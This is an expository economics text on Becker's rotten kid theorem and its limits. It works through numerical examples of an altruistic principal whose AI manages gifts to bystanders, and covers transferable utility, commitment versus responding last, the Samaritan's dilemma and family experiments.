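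Because Ana gives money to Ben, she also has a reason to avoid changes that hurt him more than they help her. Becker's example is a head of a family who turns down a better job in another city because the move would hurt his wife or children more than it would help him. Suppose Ana has 95 and Ben has 5, in thousands of dollars, and a change would earn her 3 but cost him 4. The total would fall from 100 to 99, and the amount she keeps after her gift would fall from 80 to 79.2, so she declines. If she had 70 and he had 30, she would give him nothing, so by her formula she would go ahead.

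### When the gift is large enough

Now suppose Ben can earn 5 by doing something that costs Ana 20, such as diverting water that is worth much more on her land than on his. Ana's AI can give Ben money but can't take any from him.

| Situation | Ana's income | Ben's income | Gift | Ben ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben starts poor and refrains | 95 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Ben starts poor and acts | 75 | 10 | 7 | 17 |
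| Ben starts richer and refrains | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Ben starts richer and acts | 50 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

When Ben starts with 5, the action would reduce the total from 100 to 85 and leave him 3 worse off, so he refrains. When he starts with 30, Ana already thinks he has more than his share and gives him nothing. He has no gift to lose, so he takes the 5 and harms Ana despite her goodwill.

The gift must also be larger than what Ben would gain from a wasteful action, or he won't refrain from it. If he acts, he can always keep his own income plus what the action earns him. Even if he starts with 5, he would take an action that earned him 16 and cost Ana 90, because he would end up with 21 of his own instead of 20 with her help. Once his gain exceeds the gift, the size of her loss doesn't affect his choice. Bergstrom's proof excludes such cases by assuming that the head gives to everyone no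 matter what they do.

*Rotten kids and altruism* (Collins, 2011) discusses an example from Becker's 1976 article of a selfish person who could gain $800 by costing an altruist $5,000. By the same rule, that person holds back only if the altruist's gift is more than $800. Collins considers it a weakness that someone who could gain $5,000 by costing the altruist $800 would certainly do it. But that action raises their combined income by $4,200, so the theorem predicts it too.

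Collins's point about large groups is more damaging. Suppose Ana spreads her 0.2 over ten bystanders who each have 1, and she has 90. Each should have 2% of the total, so each receives a gift of 1. If one of them can gain 0.5 by costing her 2, the total falls by 1.5 and that person ends up with 1.97 instead of 2. If each unit is $1,000, they lose $30 by costing Ana $2,000. They still have an incentive not to harm her, but a little carelessness or dislike of her would outweigh it. If they could gain more than 1, the incentive would vanish, because they would end up with more than 2 even without a gift.

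If the AI could also take from Ben, a Ben who starts with 30 would again have an incentive to refrain, because he would end up with 20 if he refrained and 17 if he acted. But even if he refrained, he would have at least 10 less than if the AI left him alone, which is a large loss for someone who behaved well.

### What the other assumptions do

The theorem requires that Ben care only about money. Bergstrom's *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989) shows by examples that it can fail without transferable utility. Utility is transferable when people can pass it to one another at a fixed rate that their actions cannot change. If Ben also values his leisure, for instance, he may work too little even though this lowers the total.

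Ana must also be content to give Ben money rather than particular goods. Becker notes that the theorem still holds for gifts in kind small enough to work like cash. Suppose Ben spends a fifth of his resources on health care, and this spending rises by 2% when his resources rise by 1%. For each dollar Ana gives him for health care, he cuts his own spending on it by 60 cents. Becker cites a study of American higher education in which each dollar of public spending in 1966–67 displaced at least 75 cents of private spending. Once Ben stops buying health care himself, the theorem need not hold. Each of them may also hold back in the hope that the other will pay, and Ben could end up with less health care than if Ana had not cared about it. A paternalistic principal may therefore get much less cooperation than the theorem predicts.

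The theorem holds only if Ana's gifts reach everyone an action affects, including those it harms. Suppose Ana has 75, Ben has 5 and their neighbour Dina has 20, and Ana cares about Ben but not about Dina. Ben can gain 5 by costing Dina 20. Ana then divides 85 with him instead of 80, so he ends up with 17 instead of 16 and she keeps 68 instead of 64. The three of them have 15 less in total, but Ana and Ben both gain, so her goodwill toward him has given her a share of what he took from Dina. Becker says the theorem also holds if gifts reach people indirectly, as when Ana supports Ben and he supports his daughter.

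The theorem requires Ben's consumption to be a normal good for Ana, meaning that she gives him more when the total is larger, but many people may not give this way. If Ana only wants Ben to have enough to live on, say 20, she will top him up to 20 whether the total is 100 or 85, so he neither gains nor loses by harming her. If she would give him 20 out of 100 but 22 out of 85, perhaps because she feels closer to him when they are poorer, he would do better by reducing the total. If a principal instead keeps the first $1 million and gives the rest to one person, that person gets every dollar above $1 million and has about as strong a reason to help as possible.

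The proof also relies on Ben being selfish. The theorem can fail if he is envious enough, contrary to Becker's claim that it holds however envious the recipients are. Suppose Ben ranks outcomes by his own income minus half of Ana's. When he starts with 5 and refrains, he ends up with 20 and she has 80, for a score of −20. If he acts, they have 17 and 68, for a score of −17, so he prefers to act. With Ana's weights, this happens whenever he counts a dollar of hers as worse than losing 25 cents of his own, but milder envy doesn't change his choice.

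Ana needs to know what everyone has. Suppose Ben can hide the 5 he earns from the harmful action. Ana sees her own 75 and believes he has 5, so she thinks he should have 16 and sends him 11. He ends up with 21, more than the 20 he would have had by refraining.

Ben has to foresee how his actions will change the gift. Da Silva (2024), in *Reevaluating the Rotten Kid Theorem*, simulated a wife with cognitive biases deciding whether to disconnect her husband's nightlight. Across 1,000 runs, the husband's contributions fell on average, and the effects on both spouses were unpredictable. The simulation mostly reflects the biases its designer put in, so it is weak evidence about how often real people make such mistakes.

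Finally, Ana must choose her gift after Ben acts. If she had already given him 15, he would take the action and end up with 25. In *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, Dijkstra (2007) points out that economic theory gives altruists conflicting advice about such situations, because an altruist who waits to see who needs help may also encourage people to need it.

### How a capable AI might change the picture

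None of these papers studies AI, so what follows is inference from the model.

An AI would probably make the information assumption easier to meet. It could notice that Ana's canal is running low and estimate what Ben's extra crop is worth, which would reveal the hidden 5. It could also tell Ben before he acts that his gift would drop from 15 to 7, so he wouldn't have to work this out himself, though he would have to believe the AI. But he might also use an AI to hide his income better, and he could reasonably object to the monitoring even if it made him richer.

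The effect on gifts is harder to predict. As an AI makes Ana richer, she gives to more people, but a large rise in her income may add little to her gifts. If Ben has 30, she gives him nothing until her own income passes 120. Doubling her income from 70 to 140 would produce a gift of 4, which is too small to stop him from doing something that earns him 5. Her income would have to exceed 145 for the gift to be large enough.

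A cheap and tireless assistant could also manage small gifts to thousands of people, so the theorem would apply to all of them, but each would have only a tiny stake in the total. If AI makes harmful actions more profitable for bystanders, restraining them will take larger gifts. AI seems more likely to solve the information problem than the problem of small gifts, because the size of the gifts still depends on how much the principal cares about the recipients.

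### The kind of efficiency the theorem delivers

The economist David Friedman, in *The Economics of Altruism*, reads the theorem as a claim about Marshall efficiency. To judge a change by this standard, you add up what each person's gain or loss is worth to them in dollars. If the sum is positive, the change is a Marshall improvement, even if some people lose by it.

Suppose a change benefits the altruist by $5 and hurts the recipient by $3. Friedman says the altruist will increase the gift by at least $3 and less than $5, so both end up better off. With her weights, Ana increases the gift by $3.40, which covers Ben's loss and gives him 20% of the $2 net gain. If the change instead hurts her by $5 and benefits him by $3, she cuts the gift by $3.40 and he ends up 40 cents worse off.

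Friedman stresses that cutting the gift isn't punishment, though it can look like it. Ana would cut it by the same amount if a storm had caused the damage, and she doesn't need to know who caused it. An AI that applied the theorem would therefore need good estimates of how well off people are, but would not need to assign blame.

Friedman's example of a rotten kid is a boy who enjoys kicking his little sister. If the kick is worth $10 to him and costs her $30, he does better by leaving her alone, because if he kicks her, his parent's later spending on the two children will leave him worse off overall. But if he would pay $40 to kick her, the theorem predicts that he will do it. The parent then adjusts the gifts so that the sister also comes out ahead by her own dollar valuation. She may still feel that nobody should be allowed to kick her for money, but the theorem doesn't include a right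 to refuse. "Efficient" behaviour can therefore include harming bystanders without asking them, if they are compensated.

### Parents and children in a laboratory

*Free-Riding and the Provision of Public Goods in the Family* (Peters, Ünür and colleagues, 2004) tested the theorem with real families in a public goods game. Players divide money between a private account and a group account, and the experimenter multiplies the money in the group account and splits it equally among them. With three players and a multiplier of 1.5, each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the contributor but raises the group's total by 50 cents. A selfish child should therefore contribute nothing when playing with strangers, but everything when playing with parents who will later even things out at home, as the theorem assumes.

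According to Munro (2015), in *Intra-household Experiments*, the researchers recruited 135 family members through a university summer programme and local primary schools in the United States, along with 20 university students for comparison. People played in groups of three or four. In the main treatments, they played eight rounds with either their family or strangers, eight with the other group, and a final eight with the first group again. The groups of strangers had the same mix of adults and children as the families.

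Parents and children both contributed more with family than with strangers, but children contributed less than parents and did not maximise the family's income. Even within families, the median contribution was less than the full amount. People who played with strangers first contributed less in the family rounds than those who played with family first, and their contributions fell as the rounds went on. If children had simply been maximising family income, the order shouldn't have mattered.

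Researchers who talked to the children afterwards found that they understood what free-riding did within the game but did not connect how they played with what their parents might do later. In the proof, Ben makes this connection by looking ahead, and otherwise he would have no selfish reason to cooperate.

The children may have had a good reason to keep the money, however, if they expected their parents to adjust little in response. A parent who pays for a child's food and clothes may not adjust that spending because of winnings from a game. The parents studied by Altonji and colleagues adjusted their gifts far less than the theorem requires. The experiment can't show whether the children made a mistake or expected little adjustment, because it did not track what parents gave them at home. It does show that having generous parents isn't enough to produce the behaviour that the theorem predicts.

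A later experiment in Zaragoza, Spain, found a smaller gap between generations. For *Intergenerational cooperation within the household*, Molina, Ferrer and colleagues had 55 families play a similar game, each with a 17- to 19-year-old, a parent and a grandparent. Over all the rounds, the young people contributed an average of 5.05 out of 10, compared with 6.21 for parents and 5.95 for grandparents. The difference largely disappeared when they played with their own families. Affection could explain this as well as the expectation of gifts could, so the result is not strong support for a theorem about selfish people.

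Becker also meant the theorem to cover couples in which one adult earns much more than the other. Munro describes an experiment by Kebede and colleagues with 1,200 married couples in Ethiopia. In some versions, one spouse divided the common pool, much as the head of the family does in Becker's theorem. Contributions did not rise above 75% in any version. But in an experiment in Japan and Colombia, couples contributed nearly everything when each person had to divide a single sum between their own money, a pool shared with their spouse and a pool shared with a stranger. Munro suggests that cooperation may depend on a strong sense of "us and them". If so, bystanders who don't see themselves as on the principal's side may cooperate less than these families did.

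### Cooperation without a say in the division

When the theorem's assumptions hold, Ben has a reason to help Ana and she has a reason not to harm him. Ben can increase the total they produce, but he has no influence over his 20% share, which Ana's preferences determine. Pollak points out that Becker's model avoids the question of strategy because the recipient can't reject an offer in the hope of a better one.

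Munro also describes an experiment with households in northern Nigeria. When husbands controlled how the common pool was shared, they took the largest share for themselves and gave second wives less than first wives.

The same rule applies to what Ben earns by his own work. If he starts with 5 and earns another 10 without affecting Ana's income, the total rises to 110 and he ends up with 22. He gains 2, and Ana gains 8 by cutting her gift. She keeps cutting it as he earns more, until his own income reaches 23.75, which is 20% of the total when she has 95. Beyond that point he receives no gift, so he keeps every extra dollar he earns and no longer has a selfish reason to care about her income.

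## Check what bystanders care about besides money

Helping Ana may deprive Ben of something that the basic rotten kid theorem leaves out, such as free time, a quiet night or a house he is fond of. Ana's gifts can make up for some of these losses in a way that keeps him cooperative, but not for all of them.

### Ben decides whether to work

Suppose Ana has 100, in thousands of dollars, and Ben has nothing but can earn 20 by working. His private utility is ln x_B if he is idle and ln x_B − 0.3 if he works, where x_B is the money he ends up with. Ana is much more generous here than in earlier examples. She maximises

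U = ln x_P + v_B,

so she counts Ben's private utility as much as her own. She makes her gift after seeing what he has done, and under this formula she always divides the money equally.

| Outcome | Ana's money | Ben's money | Ben's v | Ana's U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is idle, equal split | 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| Ben works, equal split | 60 | 60 | 3.79 | 7.89 |
| Ben works, unequal split | 52 | 68 | 3.92 | 7.87 |

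Ben stays idle because working would lower his v from 3.91 to 3.79. Both he and Ana would prefer the last row to this outcome. But once Ben has done the work, Ana prefers the equal split, so he has no reason to expect 68 unless she has committed to it beforehand.

Ben has 50 when idle and would need 67.5 to be just as content working, so he needs an extra 17.5 to make up for the effort. The work brings in 20, so it is worth doing. But Ana's gift falls from 50 to 40 when he works, which leaves him with only 10 more, less than the 17.5 he needs.

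The size of Ana's goodwill doesn't affect his choice. If she gave him 20% of the total instead of half, he would have 20 when idle and 24 when working. With either share, he gets 20% more money for working, which adds 0.18 to his v, but the effort subtracts 0.3.

Better information wouldn't help either. Even if Ana's AI measured exactly how tired Ben is, Ana would still split the money equally, because with the same amount of money, Ben gets as much good from an extra dollar whether he is tired or rested.

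### A cost that a gift can cover

Now let Ben's utility be linear in money. It is x_B if he is idle and x_B − 10 if he works. To keep Ana's equal split when he is idle, let her maximise ln x_P + ln v_B. (Under her original formula he would work too, but she would keep only 1 for herself.)

If Ben is idle, each again has 50. If he works, their money rises by 20 in total, but the effort is as bad for him as losing 10. Ana wants her money to equal his minus that 10, so she keeps 55 and he gets 65. His v is then 55, so he works, and they share the net gain of 10 equally.

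Ana now covers the cost of Ben's effort before she divides the rest, just as she would cover a loss of 10 in cash.

### The general condition

*A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* found a necessary and sufficient condition on people's utilities for the theorem to hold. Bergstrom calls it conditional transferable utility. In the most general case that satisfies it, each person's utility has the form

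u_i = A(a)x_i + B_i(a),

where a stands for everyone's actions and x_i is the money that person i ends up with. A(a) must be the same for everyone, but B_i(a) can differ from person to person. The theorem follows in four steps, counting Ana as one of the people:

1. Hold everyone's actions fixed. One more dollar adds A(a) to the utility of whoever gets it, so by moving money Ana can move utility from one person to another at a rate of one for one.
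2. Let m(a) be the total money. Adding up everyone's utility gives F(a) = A(a)m(a) + ΣB_i(a), however she divides the money.
3. Different actions change F(a) but not the one-for-one rate. If everyone's utility is a normal good for Ana, she will give each person more utility when F(a) is larger.
4. Each selfish person therefore chooses the actions that make F(a) as large as possible.

In the example with a fixed cost of effort, A is 1 and B for Ben is −10 when he works, so F rises from 100 to 110.

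The logarithmic example doesn't fit the form because no single A applies to both Ana and Ben. Since ln x_B − 0.3 is about ln(0.74x_B), Ben ranks outcomes as if each dollar were worth only 74 cents to him while he works, but Ana still values each dollar in full.

The condition matters because it stops anyone from changing how much Ana must give up to raise their utility by one unit. Suppose her AI divides 100 equally between Ben and their neighbour Dina. Ben could move somewhere cheaper, where his money would go 20% further but he would earn 10 less. The AI would then have 90 to divide, giving each of them 45. Ben's 45 would buy as much as 54 did before, so he moves, and Dina loses 5. If he had stayed and received 54 of the 100, he would have been just as well off, and Dina would have been better off with the remaining 46.

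When the condition holds, the theorem covers more than money. Suppose Ben's pump saves him 4 but keeps Ana awake, which is as bad for her as losing 6. If they would otherwise have 50 each, running the pump lowers F from 100 to 98. Ana then cuts her gift by 5, so Ben ends up with 49 instead of 50. Bergstrom's form allows for harms like this because B_i can depend on other people's actions as well as a person's own.

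Ben can still behave well when the condition fails. If effort lowered his logarithmic utility by 0.1 instead of 0.3, he would work. The condition is necessary for a guarantee that covers every altruist and every way of earning money.

### Curves that cross

Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, explains the failure using a diagram with one curve for each action the selfish person could take. Each curve shows every combination of utilities the altruist can reach after that action. For Ana and Ben, the same information fits in a table. It measures Ben's well-being by the money that would make him equally well off if he were idle, and shows the most Ana can keep at each level of his well-being.

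| Ben's well-being | Ana's money if he is idle | If he works and effort lowers ln x_B by 0.3 | If he works and effort costs him 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 79.5 | 80 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 60 |
| 70 | 30 | 25.5 | 40 |

With a fixed cost of 10, Ana can always keep 10 more if Ben works. The two curves are parallel, and both people prefer the outer one.

With the logarithmic cost, the curves cross where Ben's well-being is about 57. Below that level, Ana can keep more if he works, and above it she can keep more if he doesn't. Raising his well-being by 1 costs her 1 when he is idle and 1.35 when he works. She raises it to 50 if he is idle but only to 44 if he works, so he chooses to be idle, although she would rather he worked.

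Dijkstra proves that an altruist who moves last is certain to reach her first best, whatever form her altruism takes, if and only if the selfish people can't manipulate the price of their own utility in this way. If she doesn't reach it, the outcome is also inefficient.

This condition is wider than Bergstrom's because the altruist's help need not be money. For one bystander, Dijkstra's utilities can be written as

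U_B = G_B(a) + z and U_A = G_A(a) − F(z),

where U_A is Ana's own utility before she counts her concern for Ben. G_A and G_B are the direct effects of people's actions on Ana and Ben, z is the benefit Ben gets from her help, and F(z) is what that help costs her. (This F is a cost, not the total in Bergstrom's derivation.) The theorem holds if each extra unit of benefit costs Ana the same amount. It also holds if the cost rises, provided that at the efficient outcome a small change in Ben's actions has no direct effect on his own utility.

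Suppose Ana helps Ben by lending him her AI's time. The first hours don't disrupt her work because the system is idle at night, but later hours delay it. If Ben's choices affect only Ana's income, he still wants to maximise it, because she will lend him more time when she is richer. But if a choice also benefits Ben directly, Ana needs to lend fewer hours to bring him to any given level of well-being, so an extra hour would come from the time when the system is idle. Ben then has a reason to help himself even if it leaves Ana worse off.

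### When several people pay for something they share

Cornes and Silva (1999), in *Rotten Kids, Purity and Perfection*, seemed to have found a large exception to Bergstrom's condition. In their model, several people contribute money to a public good, and an altruist then redistributes the remaining money. If everyone contributes something, the total contributed is the amount the altruist wanted, even if the contributors' utilities don't have Bergstrom's form.

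This works because each person's final position depends only on the total spent on the public good, not on who paid. If Ben and Dina both contribute and neither wants to change the total, a small change would help neither of them, so Ana, who cares about both, has no reason to change it either.

The objection comes from Chiappori and Werning's *Comment on "Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection"* (2002). Ben and Dina contribute to a single total, and each has a preferred size for it. Unless they happen to prefer the same total, the person who wants more keeps paying after the other has stopped. At least one person almost always contributes nothing, and the proof no longer applies.

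This is a numerical version of one of Chiappori and Werning's examples. Suppose Ben has 60 and Dina has 40, and together they can spend Q on a flood wall. Ben's utility is ln x + ln Q and Dina's is ln x + 0.5 ln Q, where x is the money each has left. Ana's AI will divide whatever remains equally between them. Ben wants 50 spent on the wall, Dina wants 33, and Ana, who adds up their utilities, wants 43. Ben pays 50, Dina pays nothing, and the AI then leaves each with 25. Both would be better off with a wall costing 45, with 28 left for Ben and 27 for Dina.

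Cornes and Silva's result holds when people have identical preferences and the altruist treats them alike. It also holds in some less symmetric cases, but Chiappori and Werning show that such cases are rare coincidences.

But a small difference in preferences may do little damage. If Dina's weight on the wall were 0.9, Ana would want to spend 48.7 and Ben would spend 50. *Rotten Spouses, Family Transfers and Public Goods* (Cremer and Roeder, 2014) finds something similar for a married couple who share housework and expect bequests from their own parents. When the spouses earn the same wage and their parents' wealth isn't too different, both do some of the housework and the outcome is efficient. If their wages differ slightly, the outcome is nearly efficient. But when one spouse's parents are much richer, only that spouse contributes, and the outcome is inefficient even with equal wages.

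### Almost transferable utility

Bergstrom's form seems to rule out the common assumption that money matters less to people as they get richer, because every extra dollar adds the same amount to u_i. Gugl and Leroux (2009), in *Share the Gain, Share the Pain?*, relax this requirement with "almost transferable utility". People must still rank outcomes as they would under Bergstrom's form, but their utility can rise more slowly as they get richer. The altruist's possibilities then lie on curves instead of straight lines, but the curves still don't cross.

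The theorem still holds after this change if the altruist treats people's utilities as substitutes as well as normal goods, according to *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (Gugl and Leroux, 2015). That is, if Ben's utility became more expensive to raise, and Ana received enough to make up for it, she would choose a higher level of utility for Dina. An altruist meets both requirements if she gives less weight to gains for people who are already well off and then adds up everyone's utilities.

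The work example shows how much this helps. Suppose Ben's utility is ln(x_B − 10) when he works. A dollar still matters less to him as he gets richer, but Ana can go back to her original formula, ln x_P + v_B. She keeps 55 of the 120 and gives him 65, and he works. Effort now costs him 10 however much money he has. With ln x_B − 0.3, the cost of effort in money rises with his income. That rising cost, not the logarithm, made Ben idle, and almost transferable utility doesn't fix it.

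Gugl and Leroux's 2009 paper also identifies a benefit for bystanders that is unrelated to incentives. When utility is almost transferable and the group uses one of a broad class of sharing rules, any change in what the group can produce makes all its members better off or all of them worse off. A new technology would not help Ben at Dina's expense, as long as it didn't change what each could get alone.

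Demuynck and Potoms (2018), in *Weakening Transferable Utility*, prove that the theorem holds whenever the curves for different actions don't cross, as long as the altruist gives nobody less when the possibilities expand. This condition is weaker because some families of curves never cross even though no rescaling of people's utilities would turn them into parallel straight lines.

But this adds little when the help is money. Demuynck and Potoms find that if every dollar Ana gives Ben is a dollar she can't give Dina, preferences are sure to prevent crossing exactly when they have Bergstrom's form. In the other settings they study, the altruist has more freedom in how to divide things, but everyone must have identical preferences, which bystanders rarely have.

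Crossing curves also make it harder to judge whether a change is an improvement. Economists often ask whether the winners could compensate the losers, and Demuynck and Potoms show that this test gives consistent answers only if the curves don't cross. In the logarithmic work example, where Ben is idle at first, his working could make both him and Ana better off if they start with 50 each, but not if Ana starts with 30 and Ben with 70. An AI that approved or rejected the work without considering how they would divide the money could easily be wrong.

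### Choices with no halfway point

When people can adjust what they do by degrees, they may still cooperate to some extent even if the condition fails. Suppose Ben can choose his hours, and working a fraction e of full time earns him 20e but lowers his logarithmic utility by 0.3e². If Ana still splits the money equally, he would work about 31% of full time, but she would want him to work about 60%.

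Bergstrom's survey cites Lundberg and Pollak's 2003 paper for a dramatic failure of the theorem when families face all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to move or have a child.

Suppose Ben lives where Ana wants to build a reservoir. If he stays, they have $100, which she divides equally, so he gets $50. If he moves, they have $130, but he would be far from his friends, and each dollar would be worth only 75 cents to him. An equal split would then give him $65, worth $48.75 to him, so he stays. If he moved and they gave $60 to Ana and $70 to Ben, both would be better off, since his $70 would be worth $52.50 to him. Because he can't move only part of the way, they lose the whole gain under an equal split.

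A move can also leave someone in a weaker position for years. If Ben sells his farm, he may depend on Ana's gifts long after she has the reservoir, and her goodwill could fade or she could die. The theorem's model ends with her gift, but a cautious Ben will think about what he would have left if the gifts stopped.

### Questions about a real case

The most useful thing to ask a bystander is how much money would make up for what the principal wants, and whether that amount would change if he were richer. In the fixed-cost example, Ben would always say 10. In the logarithmic example, he would say 7 if he had 20 when idle, 17.5 if he had 50, and 35 if he had 100. When the amount rises with his income but not with other people's, he can change the price of his utility, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

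A rising sum is harmless if the action affects everyone's money alike. If Ben's choice raised local prices by 10% for both him and Ana, each would need compensation in proportion to their income, but Ben would gain no advantage over her. A problem can arise if he can make an extra dollar worth more or less to himself than to the others who share the money. Someone may well do this by taking time off when travel is cheap or by moving to an expensive city.

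It also helps to ask whether any amount of money would compensate the bystander. Suppose Ana's AI could run Ben's farm better than he does, but he wouldn't give up control at any price. Dijkstra proves that the theorem can't hold for every altruist who gives money unless money can make up for whatever people do, and this case doesn't meet that condition. No gift Ana makes afterwards will persuade Ben, so she has to leave him in control or override his wishes.

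If a group is paying for something together, you can ask each member how much the group should spend in total, given how the principal will divide what remains. Similar answers suggest the outcome will be close to what the principal wants, even if one person pays for everything. If the answers differ widely, the person who wants the most will probably decide the amount.

Where the condition fails, the principal can still estimate whether a bystander will cooperate. When Ana splits money equally, Ben works if half of what he earns is more than the 17.5 he would want to be paid for the effort. He can earn 20, so his half would be 10 and he stays idle. If he could earn 40 for the same effort, his half would be 20 and he would work.

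## Decide whether the principal should commit first or respond last

Ana has so far waited for Ben to act before deciding what to give him. She could instead fix her gift in advance and refuse to change it. That would get Ben to work in the example where he prefers to stay idle. But where he can gain 5 by costing her 20, a fixed gift would take away his reason to hold back.

### Two opposite pieces of advice

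The altruist in Becker's rotten kid theorem has to move last, but Becker did not discuss the order of moves. According to Dijkstra, Hirshleifer (1977) was the first to point out that the theorem depends on it, in *Shakespeare vs. Becker on Altruism*, which cites *King Lear*. Lear gives his kingdom to two of his daughters and then finds they have no further reason to treat him well. If he had kept something back until he saw how they behaved, even selfish daughters might have been kind.

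James Buchanan's 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, which The Independent Review republished in 2025, supports committing first instead. A helper who responds to need gives people a reason to be needy. If Ben knows that Ana will make up for whatever he fails to earn, he may earn less. She can avoid this by deciding what to give before he decides how much to work.

Buchanan described a passive and an active version of the dilemma. Dijkstra explains that a passive Samaritan's own payoff depends only on how much she gives. An active Samaritan also cares directly about what the recipient does. Once she has given, she wants him to go to work, but he would rather stay in bed. In the work example, Ana is close to the passive type, because Ben's job matters to her only because it affects his welfare and how much money she has to send.

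Ana also differs from Buchanan's Samaritan in that she is glad when Ben has more. According to a ProMarket article on the history of the idea, Buchanan's Samaritan helps in order to change the recipient's behaviour, and gets no satisfaction from giving or from seeing the recipient better off. A Samaritan who got enough satisfaction from these things might not mind the recipient staying idle, but Ana would still prefer Ben to work.

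### A fixed gift in the two examples

Take the money example first, in which Ana has 95 and Ben has 5, in thousands of dollars.

| Ana's choice | What Ben does | Ana ends with | Ben ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, then gives | Refrains | 80 | 20 |
| Fixes a gift of 15 | Takes the 5 | 60 | 25 |
| Fixes a gift of 7 | Takes the 5 | 68 | 17 |

Even if Ana foresees that Ben will take the 5, she can't stop him with a fixed gift, because he gets the gift whatever he does. Her best option is to commit to giving 7, the amount she would want to give after the damage. Both then end up with less than if she had waited.

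In the work example, Ana has 100 and Ben can earn 20 at the cost of some effort.

| Ana's choice | What Ben does | Ana's money | Ben's money | Ben's v | Ana's U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, then splits equally | Stays idle | 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| Fixes a gift of 40 | Works | 60 | 60 | 3.79 | 7.89 |
| Fixes a gift of 50 | Works | 50 | 70 | 3.95 | 7.86 |
| Fixes a gift of 60 | Stays idle | 40 | 60 | 4.09 | 7.78 |

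If the gift is fixed in advance, Ben keeps all of the 20 he earns, whereas a gift decided after he works would leave him only 10 better off. The full 20 is enough to get him to work as long as the fixed gift is below about 57. Above that, he already has so much that another 20 isn't worth the effort.

Committing to a gift of 40 gives Ana her first best, but Ben would be better off if she couldn't commit, even though her formula counts his private utility as much as her own. When she waits, he can stay idle and let her make up the difference, an advantage he loses when she commits. Any fixed gift between about 47.5 and 55 leaves both better off than waiting does, but Ana will choose 40 if she only wants the highest U.

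### When each order works

Dijkstra sets out exactly when it is right to commit first and when it is right to respond last. The model has one altruist, any number of selfish people and a single round of moves, and everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Its two conditions describe when the altruist is sure to reach her first best, whatever form her altruism takes.

If she moves first, she reaches it if and only if a small change in a selfish person's action has no net effect on anyone else when everyone is at her first best. To check this for Ben, let P_j be what it costs Ana, in her own utility, to raise person j's utility by one unit. The condition is

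(effect of Ben's action on Ana) + Σ P_j × (effect of Ben's action on j) = 0,

where the sum covers every bystander except Ben. Once the gifts are fixed, Ben looks only at his own payoff, so he chooses what Ana wants only if nothing else is at stake. The effects on others can cancel out. If a ditch on Ben's land moves 3 of income from Dina to Ana, Ana can add 3 to Dina's fixed gift and nobody but Ben has any stake in the ditch.

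A principal who moves last reaches her first best if and only if the selfish people can't change how much money it takes to raise their own utility. That condition failed when effort made Ben's dollars less valuable to him.

The two conditions are separate, so a case can meet both, either or neither.

| | Ben's action has no net effect on others | Ben's action affects others |
|---|---|---|
| Ben can't change the price of his utility | Either order works | Respond last |
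| Ben can change it | Commit first | Neither order is sure to work |

When effort costs Ben a fixed 10, the work example belongs in the top left. Ana ends with 55 and Ben with 65 whether she waits or commits first to a gift of 45.

For the bottom right, suppose Ben maintains Ana's canal. His work earns her 20 and earns him nothing, and the effort lowers his logarithmic utility by 0.3 as before. With a fixed gift, he has no reason to work. If she waits and splits the money equally, he gets 60 for working and 50 for staying idle, and the extra 10 is too little to make up for the effort. So he stays idle either way, although both would prefer him to do the work for 68.

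Dijkstra applies the same reasoning to governments, because a government that maximises social welfare is in the altruist's position. It will miss its goal if only commitment works and it can't bind itself. If responding last works, it can do what seems best at each point, and binding itself in advance may make things worse. But both conditions come from a one-off game, and Dijkstra expects altruism to occur mainly in ongoing relationships, where the last move of one year also comes before the first move of the next.

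### Keeping to a commitment

Suppose Ana fixes the gift at 40 and Ben stays idle to see whether she will give more. She now has 60 and he has 40. Sending him another 10 would raise her U from 7.78 to 7.82, so she wants to send it. If Ben expects this, he does better by staying idle, and the commitment fails.

With a gift of 50, she is instead tempted to give less. If Ben stays idle, they have 50 each and she is content. If he works, he has 70 and she has 50, so she would like 10 back. Ben has to trust her not to reduce the gift once he has done the work. Committing to 50 therefore requires her to let him keep a reward, whereas committing to 40 requires her to refuse to help him when he is short of money.

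Buchanan thought that people had become too "soft" for the first kind. In ProMarket's account, his Samaritan suffers when she withholds help and watches the recipient go hungry, so she needs "strategic courage" to do it. She might find that courage by comparing the pain now with the benefit later, or by holding to an ethic of helping only those who make an effort. But *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show it. A very altruistic principal may therefore be the least able to make a credible threat.

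Schmidtchen's *To Help or not to Help* considers three ways out of the Samaritan's dilemma and finds that only delegating the decision to an agent works. The other two are punishing the recipient in a repeated game and turning the dilemma into a one-off game with moves in sequence. According to Dijkstra, Schmidtchen was analysing the active version of the dilemma. It makes sense that moving first would fail in that version, because the recipient's idleness affects the Samaritan directly.

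*Samaritan agents?* (2003) examines whether donors of foreign aid should delegate to an agent who minds inequality less than they do. The answer depends on the donor. Donors who are not very concerned with redistribution would do better to commit to giving a larger share to recipients where aid is less productive.

The work example shows another way a less generous agent can fail. Suppose Ana's agent waits to see what Ben does, then leaves him with 20% of the money instead of half. The size of his share doesn't affect his choice, so he stays idle and ends up much poorer. A generous agent who paid a fixed 50 would get him to work. Here, whether the payment depends on Ben's need matters much more than how stingy the agent is.

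### Promises that depend on what Ben does

Instead of committing to a fixed gift or leaving her choice open, Ana can announce in advance how much she will give for each thing Ben might do. Dijkstra notes that help can be a subsidy for behaviour that benefits others, and that the difference between such a subsidy and an unconditional gift matters only when the altruist moves first.

This solves the problem of the canal. Two promises that would get Ben to maintain it are:

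- 60 if he does the work and 40 if he doesn't. He works, because 60 with the effort is as good to him as 44 without it. His v is 3.79 and Ana's U is 7.89.
- 68 if he does the work and 50 if he doesn't. He works, his v is 3.92, and Ana's U is 7.87.

Ben has good reason to welcome the second promise and object to the first. Without any promise, Ana would have given him 50 for doing nothing. The second promise keeps that 50 and adds a reward, so it can't leave him worse off. The first gets him to work by threatening to withhold 10 that she would otherwise have wanted him to have.

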